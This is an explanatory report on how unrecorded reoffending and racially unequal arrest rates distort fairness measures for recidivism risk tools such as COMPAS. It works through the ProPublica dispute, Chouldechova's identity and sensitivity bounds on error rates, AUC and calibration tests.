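# Label bias in recidivism risk tools: how errors in recorded reoffending affect racial fairness, and whether they can be corrected

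## What recidivism tools predict and what the records miss

A recidivism risk tool is a checklist or statistical model that scores a person's chance of committing another crime. In the United States, judges consult the scores when setting bail or sentencing, and prison, parole and probation officials consult them afterwards. Ideally, developers would train a tool on reoffending, meaning every new crime a person commits, whether or not anyone finds out. Nobody has that data, so they train the tool on official records, usually of new arrests, and check its accuracy against more of the same records.

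Arrest records miss a lot of crime. This is mostly an accuracy problem unless the records miss a larger share of one racial group's crime than another's, in which case it is also a fairness problem. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and label bias is error in the labels that differs systematically between groups. With enough label bias, a tool can look fair when judged against arrest records but be unfair when judged against what people actually did, or the reverse.

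### Where the tools are used

Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, write that predicting future crime was a central part of American sentencing until the mid-1970s, when states began to punish people for what they had done rather than for what they might do. Prediction came back as lawmakers looked for ways to lock up fewer people, for instance by replacing money bail. The use of a single statewide tool varies by stage. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, a survey of the states, found one for parole in 90 percent of states and for probation in 78 percent. For pretrial decisions, 27 percent of states had a single tool, and in another 54 percent local jurisdictions picked their own. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that judges in nine states were also receiving scores at sentencing in 2016.

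The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), for example, uses fifteen factors, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Four are fixed, such as age at the time of assessment. The other eleven, such as misconduct or completed programmes, can change during a sentence. Staff add up the points for each factor. For men, the general score runs from −22 to 109, and 55 or more counts as high risk, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The score also affects how much time credit prisoners earn. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days if his or her risk stays in the minimum or low band.

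PATTERN predicts any return to federal custody or any new arrest within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than driving under the influence. About 45 percent of people leaving federal prison meet that definition, according to Bureau of Prisons figures in the GAO audit. Some newer tools, surveyed by Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), replace the points with machine learning, but they still need the same outcome data, a record of what each person in a past group went on to do.

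### How an offence drops out of the record

That column nearly always holds rearrest, reconviction or return to prison, because nobody observes offending directly, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. Habit also plays a part. Recidivism was already a widely used measure of prison performance by the late 1960s, according to the National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), so agencies had long experience of counting it. Of the three measures, rearrest comes earliest and so misses the fewest real offences, which is one of the reasons its defenders prefer it. A reconviction also requires a prosecutor to file the case and a guilty plea or verdict.

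Even so, many crimes never lead to an arrest. If a man on probation steals a bicycle from a front yard, someone has to report the theft before he can be arrested for it. Using a national survey of victims, Tapp and Coen (2025) estimate in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that about 30 percent of household property crimes were reported to the police. The share was 25 percent for thefts like this one and 75 percent for motor vehicle thefts. People may not report a crime because they think it is too trivial or expect the police to do nothing about it.

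If the owner does call the police, an officer has to investigate, and a stolen bicycle is unlikely to be a priority. Then something, perhaps a witness or a camera, has to connect the man to the theft, and the police have to find and arrest him. Police cleared 17.4 percent of reported property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). "Cleared" means that they made an arrest or closed the case by "exceptional means", for example because the suspect had died.

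An arrest can also be missing from the researcher's data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters followed up defendants in Broward County, Florida, using criminal records from the county clerk's website. Those records would not include an arrest in a neighboring county.

Multiplying the national reporting and clearance rates for property crime gives roughly 5 arrests or other clearances per 100 crimes. The same calculation for serious violence gives about 29 per 100, since victims or others reported 60 percent of robberies, rapes and aggravated assaults in 2024 and police cleared 47 percent of the violent crimes reported in 2025. These figures are rough because the rates come from different years, the victim survey cannot cover murder, and the FBI counts thefts from shops while the survey covers only households.

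They are also rates per crime, but a risk tool needs a rate per person. A person who steals repeatedly has more chances to be caught. If each theft carried an independent 5.3 percent chance of arrest, a person who stole once would almost certainly be recorded as not having reoffended. The chance of a new arrest would rise to about 24 percent for a person who stole five times and about half for a person who stole thirteen times. Rearrest data therefore capture frequent offenders much more reliably than occasional ones.

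Drug offences don't fit this chain because there is usually no victim to report them. Whether a drug sale or possession is recorded depends mostly on where police are looking. Fogliato and colleagues judge that the evidence of racially unequal arrest is strongest for drug crimes and weakest for violent ones.

Records can also overstate reoffending. Police sometimes arrest people who did nothing, and the arrest then counts as a reoffence. Measures that include returns to prison can overstate it too. In *Criminologist Richard Rosenfeld helps author new report calling for more nuanced look*, a 2022 article from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Rosenfeld explained that people return to prison for technical violations, meaning breaches of their release conditions, as well as for new convictions. These measures can therefore count a missed appointment with a parole officer the same way as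 a robbery.

Researchers write Y* for the true outcome, whether the person committed a new crime, and Y for the recorded outcome, whether the file shows a new arrest. Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffended without a recorded rearrest (Y* = 1 and Y = 0) hidden recidivists. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that no one is rearrested without having committed a new crime, though they call this assumption implausible in practice.

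### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over racial fairness in these tools was argued entirely in terms of Y. It concerned COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS is less widely used before trial than a rival, the PSA. The database page *National Tools* lists COMPAS in at least 11 counties and the PSA in five states and 59 counties. But Broward County used COMPAS for pretrial release, and Florida's open-records law let ProPublica, a news organisation, get the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014.

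COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its developer labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium with high and looked for any new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The counts for black and white defendants are below.

| Defendants | New arrest within two years | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|---|
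| Black | No | 990 | 805 |
| Black | Yes | 532 | 1,369 |
| White | No | 1,139 | 349 |
| White | Yes | 461 | 505 |

Statisticians call the four cells for each group a confusion matrix, and most fairness measures are ratios calculated from it. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who got a high score. It was 45 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who got a low score. It was 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. The core charge in Angwin and colleagues' article was that the tool had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants among people with no new arrest, and had more often given white defendants low scores among people with a new arrest.

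A judge knows a defendant's score but not yet the outcome, so the relevant measure is the positive predictive value, the share of people with high scores who go on to have the outcome. In the table, it is similar for the two groups, at 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Northpointe based its defence on this near-equality, which statisticians call predictive parity.

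Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel made a related defence in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that the accepted test for bias in a score is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in each group. Among low scorers, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for high scores. The six-point gap among low scorers counts slightly against their case, but the "low" category combines four different scores. When they compared individual scores and held age and sex constant, they found no significant racial difference.

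They also compared the AUC (area under the curve) for each group, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants, so it ranked people about equally well within each group. But each AUC only compares people within the same group, so these figures can't show whether the tool flags black and white defendants fairly.

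One of the weaker objections to ProPublica came from Flores and colleagues, who complained that the reporters had reduced a three-level score to two levels and wrongly grouped medium risk with high. But when ProPublica counted only the company's own "high" category, the racial gap in false positives grew to three to one.

### Why both kinds of equality could not hold

So each side had computed its own figures correctly, and the two sets of figures seemed to point in opposite directions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this had to happen. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of the group who have the outcome, and PPV, FPR and FNR for the positive predictive value and the false positive and false negative rates. The share of the whole group who have the outcome and a high score is p × (1 − FNR). For every such person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV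 people with a high score and no outcome. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without the outcome, turns that into a false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is an identity, so it holds for any tool and any group. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was about 1.06 and 0.65, respectively. If PPV is the same in both groups, at least one of the two error rates must differ.

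Chouldechova calculates that lowering black defendants' false positive rate to the white level, with their PPV also set at the white level, would raise their false negative rate to around 0.7. The tool would then miss about seven in ten of the black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. She also describes a concurrent proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that calibration conflicts in a similar way with giving groups equal average scores, both among people who had the outcome and among people who did not. The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect, and neither was true in Broward County.

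The unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a high score brings the longest permitted penalty and a low score the shortest. If the two penalties differ by a year, the Broward error rates imply that, among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. In at least some cases, she is inclined to give up equal PPV, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

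These analyses all treat arrest records as the truth about whether a person reoffended. Angwin and colleagues describe an 18-year-old who scored 8 after taking a child's bicycle and scooter. Two years later she had no new charges, and the reporters wrote in a photo caption that she "did not reoffend". She very possibly didn't, but an absence of charges can't establish that. Flores and colleagues make the same assumption with more at stake. They correctly note that group differences in rearrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", but then conclude that the gap in average scores mostly reflects true differences in the likelihood of recidivism. Arrest data can't separate behaviour from the system's response to it, though they do list the reliance on new arrests among their study's limitations.

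Chouldechova raises the problem most directly, writing at the end of her paper that empirical findings about fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. Her mathematical identity holds for reoffending as well as rearrest, but the Broward County figures that create the conflict between the two kinds of fairness, 51 and 39 percent, are rearrest rates. If the true rates of reoffending are closer together, some of the conflict comes from how offences are recorded, and if they are further apart, the conflict is worse than it looked.

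### Label bias and the faults that resemble it

Arguments about biased data in criminal justice often conflate several problems that need different remedies. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend. If police rearrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, both groups have a recorded rate of 30 percent, which understates reoffending equally. If police rearrest 80 percent of reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other, the recorded rates are 40 and 30 percent, even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. This group difference in recording error is label bias. A model trained on these records will learn the false gap, and testing it on the same records will not reveal the error.

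Random label error has no such tilt. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and in a sample of 400 cases found that 3.75 percent were wrong, partly because of misspelled names and mistyped dates. Provided that clerks make such slips equally often for everyone, the result is noise. It makes a tool look less accurate than it is, but it doesn't invent a difference in offending between groups. (If clerks misspelled one group's names more often, this too would become label bias.)

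It is also impossible to know whether a defendant jailed until trial would have committed a burglary if released. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision, often by a judge who has seen the score, determines whose outcomes are observed. ProPublica addressed part of the problem in an analysis of how long people went before a new offence, by excluding time when a person was locked up. That corrects for lost time but gives no information about people who were never released. Releasing more people would fill in some of these missing outcomes, but it would not correct label bias, because the newly released would face the same police as everyone else.

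Bias can also enter through the facts about a person that go into the score, most obviously prior arrests. In ProPublica's statistical model of the COMPAS scores, each additional prior offence raised the odds of a medium or high score by about 31 percent, with age, sex, race, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest held constant. If police have arrested one group more readily for the same conduct, its members have longer records and get higher scores than their conduct warrants.

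An analyst who knew which people had actually reoffended could easily catch this error, because members of the more heavily policed group would reoffend less often than other people with the same score. The check can fail when the outcome is arrest. The policing that lengthened a person's record also raises their chance of another arrest in the next two years, so the arrest data match the inflated score. A tool with this fault could pass the calibration test that Flores and colleagues applied to COMPAS.

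## How unrecorded reoffending changes each fairness measure

### Training on arrests

Label bias first enters a tool when developers train it. Suppose two men leaving jail each have a 60 percent chance of committing a new crime in the next two years. If the first man reoffends, police have a 70 percent chance of arresting him for it. For the second man, who lives in an area with fewer patrols, that chance is 60 percent. The first man therefore has a 42 percent chance of rearrest (0.6 × 0.7), and the second has a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6). A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would give them scores of 42 and 36, even though they are equally likely to reoffend.

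With a cut-off of 40 percent, the six-point difference means that the first man is labelled high risk and the second isn't. A 40 percent chance of rearrest corresponds to a 57 percent chance of reoffending in the first man's area and a 67 percent chance in the second man's. Anyone whose real risk falls between those two figures is therefore labelled high risk if he lives in the first area but not if he lives in the second.

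In Fogliato and colleagues' general rule, a person's chance of rearrest is the chance of reoffending multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ (gamma) is the chance that the records miss a reoffender. The training data show only the product. A 42 percent chance of rearrest could mean a 60 percent risk of reoffending with 70 percent recording, or a 70 percent risk with 60 percent recording, and collecting more arrest data will not show which is correct.

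The model can score the two men differently only if it has some information connected to policing. Without any, and with equal numbers of men like each of them, it would give both a score of 39. Most developers leave race out of their tools, but other inputs can carry the same information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less in the past, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, he or she is also less likely to offend in future. But a model trained on arrests will give that person the higher score, because another arrest is more likely, and so will rank the two people in the wrong order. This is a worse error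 than exaggerating a real difference.

Including race in a model is a good remedy for inflated arrest histories when the outcome data are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the model can then learn to give less weight to black defendants' past drug arrests, since those arrests are less predictive of future crime. If the outcome is also arrest, including race can backfire, because the model can use it to predict differences in policing. They call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" and warn that it may lead models to underestimate white defendants' risk.

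### Testing on arrests

The error won't show up in later arrests, because 42 percent of the people with a score of 42 will have a new arrest. A model that gave both men 39 would treat them more fairly but predict rearrest slightly less well, so the improvement would look like a loss of accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this argument about COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that if arrest records are biased, prediction errors measured against those records are a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by making a tool fairer.

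Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much of the racial gap in risk scores a comparison based on arrests can hide. They used records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four existing tools would give. Among people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range, depending on the tool. The researchers then used national surveys of drug use and crime victims to simulate the offences that had not led to an arrest, and matched people on offences instead of arrests. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 percent.

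This comparison is about past arrests, which go into the score, rather than the later arrests used to test it. The exact figures are also uncertain because they depend on applying national survey rates to a single county.

 

### A model of the missing offences

Fogliato and colleagues calculate how far each fairness measure could move if a given number of offences were missing from the records, without trying to estimate how many are missing. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how large an unseen error must be to change a conclusion.

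Fogliato and colleagues keep the assumption that every new arrest reflects a real new crime, so the records can err only by missing offences. They also assume that the records miss offences only by white defendants. They make this second assumption to simplify the algebra, not because they believe police catch every black reoffender. They suggest thinking of the missing cases as the extra ones among white defendants, beyond those missed among black defendants.

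α (alpha) is the share of all white defendants who were hidden recidivists, so an α of 0.12 means 120 in every 1,000. Some hidden recidivists had low scores (α0) and the rest had high scores (α1). The table below scales ProPublica's counts for white defendants to 1,000 people, again treating medium scores as high.

| White defendants, per 1,000 | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 464 | 142 |
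| New arrest | 188 | 206 |
| Did not reoffend | 464 − hidden recidivists with low scores | 142 − hidden recidivists with high scores |
| Reoffended | 188 + hidden recidivists with low scores | 206 + hidden recidivists with high scores |

Correcting the record moves a person from one row to another but never between columns, because the score came first. Write p00, p01, p10 and p11 for the four recorded cells as shares of the group, where the first digit is 1 for a new arrest and the second is 1 for a high score. The true rates, marked with a star, are then:

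FPR* = (p01 − α1)/(p00 + p01 − α)

FNR* = (p10 + α0)/(p10 + p11 + α)

PPV* = (p11 + α1)/(p01 + p11)

If α is known but its split between low and high scores is not, each rate has a lowest and a highest possible value:

| Measure | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | (p01 − α)/(p00 + p01 − α) | p01/(p00 + p01 − α) |
| False negative rate | p10/(p10 + p11 + α) | (p10 + α)/(p10 + p11 + α) |
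| Positive predictive value | p11/(p01 + p11) | (p11 + α)/(p01 + p11) |

The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend. Removing hidden recidivists from that group shrinks it by α, whatever their scores. If they all had low scores, the number of false positives stays the same and the rate rises to its maximum. If they all had high scores, they were correct predictions miscounted as false positives, and removing them lowers the rate to its minimum.

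Correcting the false negative rate means counting the hidden recidivists among the people who reoffended. The corrected rate is highest if they all had low scores, because each of them is then a false negative, and lowest if they all had high scores.

Counting unrecorded reoffending can only raise the positive predictive value or leave it unchanged. The number of people with high scores stays the same, and each of them whose reoffending went unrecorded moves from the false positives to the true positives.

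### What 120 hidden recidivists could do

Fogliato and colleagues use an α of 0.12 because it would raise white defendants' reoffending rate to 51 percent, the recorded rate for black defendants. This lets them test a popular reading of the COMPAS dispute, that the error rates differ only because the base rates do. The table below shows four ways of dividing the 120 between high and low scores.

| Group and assumption | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
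|---|---|---|---|
| White, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, all 120 had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, 28 had high scores and 92 low | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| White, 63 had high scores and 57 low | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, all 120 had high scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

Both error-rate gaps remain under every possible split. White defendants' false positive rate is at most 29 percent, compared with 45 percent for black defendants, and their false negative rate is at least 37 percent, compared with 28 percent. Under Chouldechova's identity, equal base rates allow a tool to equalise all three measures but don't guarantee that it will, and on these assumptions COMPAS does not.

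The positive predictive value is much less stable. The recorded value is four points lower for white defendants than for black defendants, but it would be higher for white defendants if as few as 14 of the 120 hidden recidivists had high scores. A high score would then mean a greater chance of reoffending for a white defendant than for a black one. If all 120 had high scores, the value for white defendants would be 31 points higher. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS rested on near-equality in this measure, so it holds only if almost all the hidden recidivists had low scores.

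*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reproduced these bounds with a general computer method and then examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. Predictive parity was again among the most fragile measures. The most robust was demographic parity, which requires a tool to give high scores to the same share of each group, regardless of who reoffends. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 35 percent of white defendants and 59 percent of black defendants, and unrecorded reoffending doesn't change those figures.

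According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters also made a mistake in building their two-year dataset, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The positive predictive values above are therefore probably too high in absolute terms, but the mistake has little effect on the recorded false positive and false negative rates.

### Which splits are plausible

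The recorded false positive rate of 23 percent is calculated over everyone with no new arrest, which includes both people who did not reoffend and the 120 hidden recidivists. If more than 23 percent of the hidden recidivists (at least 28 people) had high scores, the true false positive rate must be below 23 percent, and the gap with black defendants is wider than the records show.

The same reasoning applies to false negatives. The tool gave low scores to 48 percent of the white defendants with a new arrest. If it gave low scores to a larger share of the hidden recidivists, meaning at least 58 of the 120, white defendants' actual false negative rate is higher than the recorded one, and the racial gap in false negative rates is wider too.

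Both gaps could be narrower than they look only if fewer than 28 of the hidden recidivists had high scores and also more than 63 did, which is impossible. So if the black defendants' rates are correct, at least one of the gaps is as wide as recorded or wider. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of hidden recidivists. They assume only that the tool gives high scores more often to people with a new arrest than to people without one, as any useful tool does.

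They also think it unlikely that the true gap in false negatives is narrower than the recorded one. For it to be narrower, hidden recidivists would need to have scored higher, on the whole, than the reoffenders police caught. The reverse is more likely, because arrest data best capture frequent offenders, who tend to have the long records that raise a score.

The extreme rows of the table are also hard to believe, because when Fogliato and colleagues simulated a chance of arrest that rose or fell smoothly with a person's risk, the hidden recidivists were spread across the range of scores. But arrest data alone can't rule out the extremes. Suppose everyone with some characteristic reoffends but police catch only 60 percent of them, while everyone else reoffends less than half the time and is always caught. A model trained on those arrests, with a cut-off of 50 percent, would give every hidden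 recidivist a high score.

### If the missing cases are random

An analyst can replace the ranges with single figures by assuming more. Suppose police miss white reoffenders at random, so that low scorers who reoffend are as likely to escape arrest as high scorers who do. With 120 hidden reoffenders, there are 514 white reoffenders per 1,000 defendants and police have caught 394 of them, a recording rate of 77 percent. Of those 394, 52 percent had high scores. The same share of the hidden 120 should have high scores, which gives 63 high scorers and 57 low scorers.

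The false negative rate stays at 48 percent because the reoffenders whom police caught are a representative sample of all reoffenders. The positive predictive value rises from 59 percent to 77 percent, the recorded value divided by the recording rate.

The false positive rate for white defendants falls from 23 to 16 percent. In the recorded data, 142 of the 606 white defendants with no new arrest had high scores and so count as false positives. But 63 of those 142 did reoffend, so their high scores were correct. Removing all 120 hidden recidivists leaves 79 false positives among 486 people. The rate for black defendants stays at 45 percent by assumption, so the gap widens from 21 points to 29. Black defendants who did not reoffend are now 2.7 times as likely as white ones to have a high score, up from 1.9 times.

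This assumption is convenient, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give analysts a false sense of security. It fixes the false negative rate however many offences are missing, which is a reason to doubt it. It also can't hold in the COMPAS data unless at least 59 percent of white reoffenders are recorded, because the actual positive predictive value is the recorded value divided by the recording rate, and can't exceed 100 percent. If the recording rate is lower, there are too few high scorers without a new arrest to make up their share of the unrecorded reoffenders. More of the unrecorded reoffenders must then be low scorers, and the actual false negative rate must be above 48 percent.

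Fawkes and colleagues also consider the opposite error, in which police catch every reoffender but also arrest some people who did nothing. If those false arrests are random among people who did not reoffend, they do not change the false positive rate. Of every 1,000 black defendants, 514 had a new arrest. If 50 of those 514 had committed no new crime, correcting their records would leave the group's false positive rate at 45 percent but lower its false negative rate from 28 to 25 percent and its positive predictive value from 63 to 59 percent. Missed offences by white defendants and false arrests of black defendants can therefore shift the comparison in the same direction.

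### When both groups have hidden recidivists

Police also miss some black reoffenders. The formulas still work, because the bounds for each group use only that group's data. But comparing the groups becomes much harder, because the rates for black defendants are then ranges rather than single values.

Suppose there are 120 hidden recidivists per 1,000 defendants in each group. The possible ranges now overlap:

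| Measure | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% to 29% | 27% to 60% |
| False negative rate | 37% to 60% | 23% to 42% |

If the hidden recidivists all had high scores in the black group and low scores in the white group, the false positive rate would be slightly higher for white defendants, at 29 percent against 27 percent. If they all had low scores in the black group and high scores in the white group, the false negative rate would be higher for black defendants, at 42 percent against 37 percent. Neither arrangement is likely, but both are consistent with the arrest data.

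Adding the assumption that police catch black reoffenders at least as often as white ones isn't enough to establish the direction of the true gap. In the example, police catch 81 percent of black reoffenders and 77 percent of white reoffenders, and either gap can still reverse. Fogliato and colleagues reach the same conclusion algebraically. To infer the direction, an analyst has to set limits on the number of hidden recidivists with low scores and with high scores in each group. The assumption may also be false for some crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that police are somewhat more likely to arrest white offenders than black offenders for robbery and assault.

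If the missing cases are random within each group, each measure again has a single value for any given pair of recording rates. The false negative rates stay at 48 percent for white defendants and 28 percent for black defendants whatever the recording rates are, but the other measures depend on them. If police catch 80 percent of black reoffenders and 75 percent of white reoffenders, the false positive rates are 35 percent for black defendants and 15 percent for white defendants, a gap close to the recorded one. The positive predictive values are both 79 percent. If police catch only 70 percent of white reoffenders, the white group's positive predictive value rises to 84 percent, and COMPAS no longer meets the standard its developer chose.

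## The case that small recording errors undermine fairness findings

Critics of arrest-based testing argue that even if COMPAS predicts rearrest equally well for black and white defendants, this is weak evidence that it predicts reoffending equally well, because a small difference in how often police catch reoffenders of each race could reverse the result. The founding work for this view is Fogliato and colleagues' 2020 sensitivity analysis. Besides error rates, they examined the two results that COMPAS's defenders had relied on, equal AUCs and calibration, and calculated how many unrecorded reoffenders it would take to overturn each.

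In the strongest version of this argument, anyone who calls a tool fair must show that police catch nearly equal shares of black and white reoffenders at every score. If the shares are equal, the true rates are the recorded rates scaled up by a single factor, and a tool that is calibrated for rearrest is also calibrated for reoffending, even if police miss a lot of crime. But no one can tell from arrest records whether the shares are nearly equal, and there are ordinary reasons for them to differ. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that parole and probation conditions affect rearrest more directly than they affect reoffending, so a group with more people under supervision may have more of its offences recorded.

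### Ranking accuracy

COMPAS's AUC, the probability that it ranks a person with a new arrest above a person without one, is close to 0.69 in both groups. ProPublica quoted Northpointe's own rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or above is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate.

A small example shows how one missing record can change an AUC. Four of ten people have a new arrest, and their scores are 9, 7, 6 and 3. The other six have scores of 10, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each person who has an arrest with each person who doesn't gives 24 pairs. The person with the arrest has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.63. Now suppose one of the six did reoffend. If it was the person with a score of 10, correcting the record raises the AUC to 0.80 (20 of 25 pairs). If it was the person with a score of 1, the correction lowers it to 0.44 (11 of 25), which is worse than guessing.

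Fogliato and colleagues did the same with the COMPAS data, again assuming that the records miss only white reoffenders. With an α of 0.05, or about 123 missed reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With an α of 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. COMPAS might therefore rank white defendants hardly better than a coin toss, or much better than it ranks black defendants.

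These ranges come from putting all the hidden recidivists at the bottom or the top of the scale. If police miss white reoffenders at random instead, the change is much smaller and can be worked out directly. Write h for the share of people with no new arrest who did reoffend. Comparing a caught reoffender with a hidden one is a coin toss, so:

recorded AUC = (1 − h) × true AUC + h × 0.5

If α is 0.05, h is about 8 percent and the true AUC is 0.71; if α is 0.12, h is about 20 percent and the true AUC is 0.74. In either case, COMPAS would be somewhat more accurate for white defendants than it appears from the records, but its AUC would be far from both 0.51 and 0.84.

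### Two tests of calibration

Two groups with the same score will almost never have exactly the same rearrest rate, if only by chance. Researchers therefore use a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a tool fails if chance would do so less than 5 percent of the time.

One version of the test uses logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. In its simplest form, the analyst fits this equation, where "white" is 1 for white defendants and 0 for black defendants:

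log odds of the outcome = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × white

If b2 is zero, black and white defendants with the same score have the same chance of the outcome. If b2 is negative, white defendants have the outcome less often than black defendants with the same score, so the tool overestimates white defendants' risk relative to black defendants'. The tool fails the test if b2 is further from zero than chance would explain. Analysts can also add a term that lets the effect of the score differ by race.

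COMPAS passes this test on recorded arrests. Fogliato and colleagues found that it can fail once α reaches 0.04, depending on the hidden recidivists' scores. At an α of about 0.07, it fails whatever those scores are.

The chi-squared test requires no assumption about how risk rises with the score. At each score, the analyst calculates how many people of each race would have the outcome if both groups had the same rate, and compares those expected counts with the actual ones. The analyst then squares each difference, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results.

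Because the test squares the gap between the groups at each score, a few hidden recidivists affect the result much more if they all have the same score. Suppose 100 white and 300 black defendants have a certain score, and 70 percent of each group have a new arrest. If 20 of the white defendants without a new arrest are hidden recidivists, counting them raises the white rate to 90 percent and adds 16 to the test statistic. If the 20 were spread evenly over ten such scores, they would add only about 1.4 in total. A tool with ten possible scores fails the test when the statistic exceeds about 18, and chance alone typically contributes about 10.

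In the COMPAS data, 20 people whose reoffending went unrecorded are enough to make the tool fail the chi-squared test if they all scored 8. If their scores are spread out, it takes 30. The table below uses ProPublica's counts to express each result as a number of people and as the share of white reoffenders whom police would have caught.

| Result for COMPAS | Hidden white recidivists | Share of white defendants | Share of white reoffenders caught |
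|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test fails, all at score 8 | 20 | 0.8% | 98% |
| Chi-squared test fails, spread out | 30 | 1.2% | 97% |
| Regression test can fail | About 98 | 4% | 91% |
| Regression test always fails | About 172 | 7% | 85% |

These are small numbers for arrest data. At the 3.75 percent error rate that ProPublica found in its record matching, about 92 white defendants would have wrong records. The errors ProPublica found affected both races and were not all missed arrests, but it is hard to put much trust in a test result that 20 or 30 wrong labels can reverse. The small number needed also suggests that COMPAS passed the chi-squared test fairly narrowly.

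### How the worst allocation is found

The worst case for the AUC is easy to find, because moving a hidden recidivist to a lower score can never raise the AUC. The calibration tests have no such shortcut, and 98 hidden recidivists can be divided among ten scores in up to 3.6 trillion ways, too many to try one by one. Fogliato and colleagues used a greedy search, which relabels one person at a time, choosing whichever score pushes the test result furthest at that step.

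A greedy search is quick, but it may miss the best answer because a step that looks worse at first can lead to a better final result. This matters little for the claim that COMPAS can fail at an α of 0.04, since finding one allocation that fails is enough to show it, and a smaller α might also be enough. The claim that every allocation fails at 0.07 is harder to establish by searching, because the search could have missed an allocation that passes.

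### What a plausible allocation does

Fogliato and colleagues themselves call worst-case analysis "overly conservative". It assumes that the hidden recidivists have exactly the scores that do the most damage to a particular test, and police have no reason to miss people in that pattern. The table below compares the worst case with milder ones, using two score categories for simplicity. "At random" again means that police miss low-scoring and high-scoring reoffenders equally often.

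| Group and assumption | Reoffending rate, low scores | Reoffending rate, medium or high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black, as recorded | 35% | 63% |
| White, as recorded | 29% | 59% |
| White, 4% hidden, all with low scores | 35% | 59% |
| White, 4% hidden, all with medium or high scores | 29% | 71% |
| White, 4% hidden, at random | 32% | 65% |
| White, 7% hidden, at random | 34% | 70% |
| White, 12% hidden, at random | 38% | 77% |

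White defendants have lower recorded reoffending rates than black defendants in both score categories. COMPAS could therefore be better calibrated than it looks if a few white recidivists went unrecorded. With 4 percent hidden at random, the larger of the two gaps shrinks from six percentage points to three. If all the hidden recidivists had low scores, the gap among low scorers would disappear.

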